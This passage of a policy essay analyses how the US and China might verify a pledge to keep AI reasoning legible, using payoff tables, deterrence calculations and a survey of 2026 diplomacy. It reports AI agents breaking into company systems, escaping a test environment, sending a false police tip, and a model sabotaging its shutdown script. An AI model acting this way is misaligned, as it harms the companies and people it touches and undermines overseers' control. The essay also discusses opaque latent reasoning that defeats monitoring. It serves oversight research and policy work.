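Companies use their best models internally before selling them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes internal use lasting weeks or months before release, including at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Inspectors would therefore need access throughout a model's development. METR's arrangements show that a company can grant this access.

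Military models are harder to check, because a government would not let a rival's inspectors read the reasoning of a model that plans cyberattacks and might refuse to admit the model existed. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors see less of it. They also propose research into data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine and fit with monitors before the army moved them to a secret location.

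If a treaty exempted military models, a state could move its most advanced work into the exemption. A narrower rule would require each government to submit the code of its military models to the joint centre only for the depth calculation. The rival would learn how many of the submitted models were under the ceiling, which is still more than some armies would want to reveal. It would have no assurance that every model had been submitted.

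To find data centres that a rival is hiding, a state would have to observe from outside, much as the United States did with Soviet missiles. Satellites can photograph large data centres, and infrared images can show the heat they give off. Records of chip sales, construction and power supply may reveal a project too large for its stated purpose. The rival could build underground or under water, but Baker and colleagues point out that this would take more contractors, any of whom might talk.

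These sources can indicate where a rival is running AI and on what scale. Power measurements may also help distinguish training from ordinary use, though they usually require on-site equipment. None of these sources shows whether a model reasons in words. Harack and colleagues doubt that hacking or espionage could provide reliable, continuous access to the details of a rival's computations.

Outsiders can calculate the depth of an open-weight model and test what a commercial model can do without a chain of thought. They can do neither with a secret military model, so evidence about its design would have to come from a spy, a defector or a leak.

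## Getting rivals to agree and comply

Inspectors would have little chance of finding a secret military model, so compliance with a pledge to keep AI reasoning legible would depend partly on each state's own reasons for honoring it. Each state would weigh the drawbacks of legible reasoning against the benefit of being able to oversee its own models, and consider what its rival was likely to do.

### The monitorability tax

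Delaney and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" more broadly than OpenAI does. They mean everything a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable, including whatever it loses by avoiding latent reasoning, and they compare this with the benefit to society.

Nobody can measure that part of the tax until latent-reasoning models outperform the best ordinary ones. Savings of 50 to 90 per cent have been reported for some looped models. If those savings held for a company that spends $1 billion a year running ordinary models, its tax would be $500 million to $900 million a year. In an informal poll of AI safety specialists, the median guess was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reached human-level general ability, but the guesses varied hugely.

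The developer bears the whole tax but gets only part of the benefit, because an AI accident would also harm people outside the company. Delaney and colleagues call this a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models monitorable, but each may fear losing business to a rival that doesn't.

They argue that the size of the tax determines the kind of coordination needed. If the tax is small, companies could keep a voluntary agreement, since none would gain much by breaking it. If it is larger, some company would probably break the agreement, and a government would have to bind all its developers by law. If the tax is so large that the government fears losing its AI industry to foreign competitors, it will want those competitors' governments to accept the same rule. A treaty is therefore needed only when the tax is high, which is also when the parties have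 the most to gain by cheating.

### A two-state example

Suppose two rival states each choose whether their most capable models will reason legibly or opaquely. The scores below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

- Being able to oversee its own models is worth 5 points to a state.
- The rival's ability to oversee its models is worth 3 points, because an accident there could spread.
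- Keeping reasoning legible costs the state the tax.
- If only one state goes opaque, it gains a lead and the other falls behind. Falling behind costs more than leading gains, on the assumption that governments fear being dominated more than they value dominating.

If both states go opaque, each scores zero.

| | Small tax | Medium tax | Large tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gain from leading | 1 | 2 | 6 |
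| Loss from falling behind | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| **Score if both are legible** | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| **Score if only the rival is legible** | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| **Score if only this state is legible** | 2 | −2 | −7 |
| **Score if both are opaque** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the legibility tax is small, a state does better by staying legible whatever its rival does, so it needs no treaty. It scores 7 instead of 4 against a legible rival, and 2 instead of 0 against an opaque one.

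With a medium tax, the state does best by copying its rival. If the rival is legible, the state gets 6 by staying legible and 5 by becoming opaque. If the rival is opaque, those payoffs are −2 and 0. Both states would be content to stay legible, but either might become opaque if it wrongly believed that the other already had. They mainly need reliable information about each other, which a modest agreement could provide.

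With a large tax, each state does better by going opaque whatever its rival does. It scores 9 instead of 5 if the rival stays legible, and 0 instead of −7 if the rival goes opaque. Both states therefore go opaque and score 0, although each would have scored 5 if both had stayed legible. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stay legible will not solve it alone.

The general rule compares the value of overseeing one's own models, v, with the costs of doing so:

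- The state stays legible on its own if v is greater than the tax plus the loss from falling behind.
- It stays legible only if its rival does when v lies between that sum and the tax plus the gain from leading.
- It defects if v is less than the tax plus the gain from leading.

If the tax were above 8, both states would be worse off with legible AI reasoning than with opaque reasoning, because the two kinds of oversight together are worth only 8 to each state. Neither state would then have a reason to sign any agreement.

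### How detection and penalties change the result

In the large-tax case, a state that cheats on a legible rival scores 9 instead of 5, a gain of 4. If p is the chance that the rival detects the cheating and F is the penalty that follows, the state complies when

p × F > 4

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 95% | More than 4.2 |
| 50% | More than 8 |
| 20% | More than 20 |
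| 5% | More than 80 |

The penalty has to match the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect, such as the use of an undeclared model.

False alarms raise the required penalty further, because a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply. If inspectors detect half of all cheating but wrongly accuse an honest state 10 per cent of the time, the penalty must exceed 10 instead of 8.

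The most believable penalty is for the rival to stop complying too, since it would score 0 by going opaque and −7 by staying legible alone. If the rival found out immediately, the cheater's score would fall from 9 to 0, and that penalty would deter cheating when the chance of detection is above 44 per cent. If the cheater enjoyed its lead for half the period before anyone noticed, it would lose only 4.5 points, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 89 per cent.

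Deterrence also depends on how long the states expect their rivalry to last. Suppose they earn these scores every year, and both stay opaque for good once the rival detects cheating. If there is a 90 per cent chance each year that the rivalry will continue into the next, a 9 per cent annual chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the chance of continuing is only 50 per cent, the annual chance of detection must be 80 per cent. A government that expects AI to settle the contest soon would therefore be very hard to deter.

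### Comparing the incentives with telemetry

A state that encrypted its missile telemetry could still read it, so v was close to zero. Without those 5 points, a state in the small-tax column would score 2 if both states were legible and 4 if only it went opaque, so even a small tax would lead it to defect. Compliance with the missile clauses therefore had to depend on fear of detection and on whatever else the treaty offered. An AI power has a further reason to comply, because latent reasoning can be unreadable even to the state that owns the system.

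The incidents of 2026 suggest this reason is substantial. O'Keefe and Winter, two legal scholars, list several in *Suspicious Minds* (2026). OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems and Hugging Face's, Google's Gemini escaped from an outside test environment and hacked several companies, and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one incident happened during the institute's own testing. It says developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, so they need to be able to track what agents do and work out afterwards what went wrong. OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, its arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

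A large enough lead from latent reasoning could still outweigh all this. A government might also expect to control its models by watching their actions, or it might trust them. The state with less computing power has more to gain from a design that needs less of it. American chip controls make computing scarcer in China, so they may make legible reasoning a greater burden for Chinese developers. No known source makes this connection, but it suggests that the US cannot treat chip controls and a legibility pledge as unrelated.

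Progress in interpretability could also weaken the incentive. If a developer learned to read its own model's internal numbers and kept the method secret, latent reasoning would work much like encrypted telemetry, hiding the reasoning from rivals but not from the developer. Sharing interpretability methods would avoid this, though a state might not want to.

A frightening accident could make both governments value oversight more. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes a scenario in which a verified slowdown begins after such a warning. But an agreement made in a crisis might not last, and its collapse could be dangerous because developers would rush to apply years of accumulated computing power to designs they had been forbidden to use, and hidden reasoning could improve very quickly.

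### Where US-China diplomacy stands

No government is known to have proposed a pledge to keep AI reasoning legible. The United States and China have been discussing AI incidents and human control, but have said little publicly about how either would check what the other does.

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Chip export controls were not part of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their existing trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

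When President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States ended on 25 September, the two countries had agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders signed no formal AI agreement. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails while his officials discussed them.

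Bessent said on 10 November that the next talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Tests of legible reasoning would fit under either topic. A week later, the talks were still pending. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the talks took place before the end of November.

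Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The accounts of what they said about AI differ:

| Source | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain "under human control" |
| Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) | Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation |
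| BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) | The leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" |
| AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) | Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions neither the guardrails nor military decisions. The agreement Bessent described would still be useful to someone drafting a legibility clause. An officer who has to approve a model's recommendation without knowing how the model reached it can do little more than rubber-stamp it. Legible reasoning would help to show whether human involvement was real, and the clause could protect that reasoning for this purpose. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as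 trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

Xi's call for human control is compatible with a legibility pledge, but it does not commit China to one. Chinese laboratories' practice is more encouraging. DeepSeek put considerable effort into making the CoT of its R1 model readable. OpenAI compared its models' monitorability with that of three outside models whose full CoTs were available, and two of the three were Chinese (a DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking). But publishing a CoT is a commercial choice, and a company can reverse it with its next model.

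### The argument that Beijing would cheat

In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research institute, published *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, in which Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any AI arms control with China. They write that China favours such agreements partly because "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader.

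Their historical evidence is Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty, Soviet arms control violations and China's record on trade agreements. They also consider verification nearly impossible, because the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. They would rather the United States deny China chips, chipmaking tools and talent, and develop its own AI as fast as possible.

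Their strongest point is about unequal enforcement. The payoff example assumes that both states can cheat equally easily. If American developers had to obey a domestic law and could expect employees to report breaches, while Chinese developers faced neither constraint, the United States would risk being the only state whose AI reasoning stayed legible. No inspection method available today would remove that risk for secret models.

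The verification argument is weaker against a legibility clause than against a ban on particular uses. A model's depth does not change when its user switches from legal work to phishing, so inspectors could check the design without monitoring every use. They would still need access to the design, and Dodge and Hochberg are right that states and companies guard such access closely. According to a note at the end of their article, Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

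Their evidence about China's intentions is indirect. Versailles shows that a treaty fails when its members will not enforce it, and the Soviet record was mixed, with some breaches corrected after complaints. Neither case involved a rule whose violation might also leave the violator unable to read its own AI's reasoning. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the testers told it to allow the shutdown. If models behave like this, both governments have more reason to want to read the models' reasoning, even without a treaty.

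A Chinese government might still accept the danger and cheat if it thought latent reasoning would give it a decisive lead, and so might an American one. The sceptics tend to treat cheating as part of China's character, but in the payoff example it depends on the tax and the chance of detection, which the parties could try to change.

Former American officials quoted by Chow argued that AI safety talks are also useful because they give Washington valuable information about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This supports holding talks even if China would break an agreement, but China would presumably learn about the United States too. Either government might say very little if it thought the other was there mainly to collect intelligence.

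### Smaller first steps

Companies could begin without a treaty. The Frontier Model Forum, which American developers founded, recommends that the industry treat monitorability as a key safety feature. A company might, for example, reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much less legible. However, the Forum says other considerations may override its recommendations. The recommendations are therefore weakest when legibility requires a large sacrifice, which is when a company is most tempted to give it up.

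Davies and Bearman argue that shared disclosure would reassure developers who will accept the tax only if their competitors do too. In the payoff example, this could be enough in the medium-tax case. They doubt that reputation alone will preserve monitorability, because Astra was released despite the criticism. But they focus on American companies, and disclosure would reassure a rival government somewhat less, since it may suspect that the reports leave out the models that matter most.

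The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has more political weight. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
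- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors

Mascellino's account does not mention chains of thought, but an auditor could hardly judge whether a company's monitoring worked without asking whether its models could be monitored. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they could adopt a common test at those meetings.

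The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A Chinese negotiator would have little reason to treat such a promise as a commitment by the United States.

The monitorability reports Constantin describes already go to a public authority under the European Union's code of practice. The code is voluntary too, but following it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. Washington and Beijing could learn from these filings what a workable report looks like. But neither government would receive them automatically, and the filings would probably never cover a model used only in secret.

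Domestic law could make legibility worthwhile for a company even if no competitor provided it. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make models more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinize. A court deciding who is responsible for an AI agent's break-in may need to know what the agent was trying to do and whether its developer could have foreseen it. A preserved chain of thought could help answer both questions.

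If prosecutors enforcing such a law used every incriminating CoT against the company that kept it, they would create the legal pressure on CoTs that Korbak and colleagues feared. A better rule would put a developer in a worse legal position for failing to produce a legible record than for producing an embarrassing one. Governments could also refuse to buy models that failed agreed legibility tests. Neither measure requires a foreign government's consent, and both would raise v for the companies concerned.

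Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building verification methods now, however large the tax turns out to be. They also want researchers to look for ways to monitor and control next-generation architectures, in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail.

The US-China dialogue could take up some of this work without exposing either side's secrets, although neither government is known to have suggested it. Experts from both countries could calculate the depth of the same published models, such as Google's Gemma and those from DeepSeek, and compare their results. They could also run the same readability tests in English and Chinese. The incident channel could include a question about whether investigators were able to read the model's reasoning.

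If that went well, the two governments could make matching one-year statements like those the superpowers made on telemetry in July 1991. Each might promise that its developers would report the depth of their most capable models and build none deeper than an agreed limit. The promises would not cover secret models, and each government could let its own lapse if the other's reports stopped.
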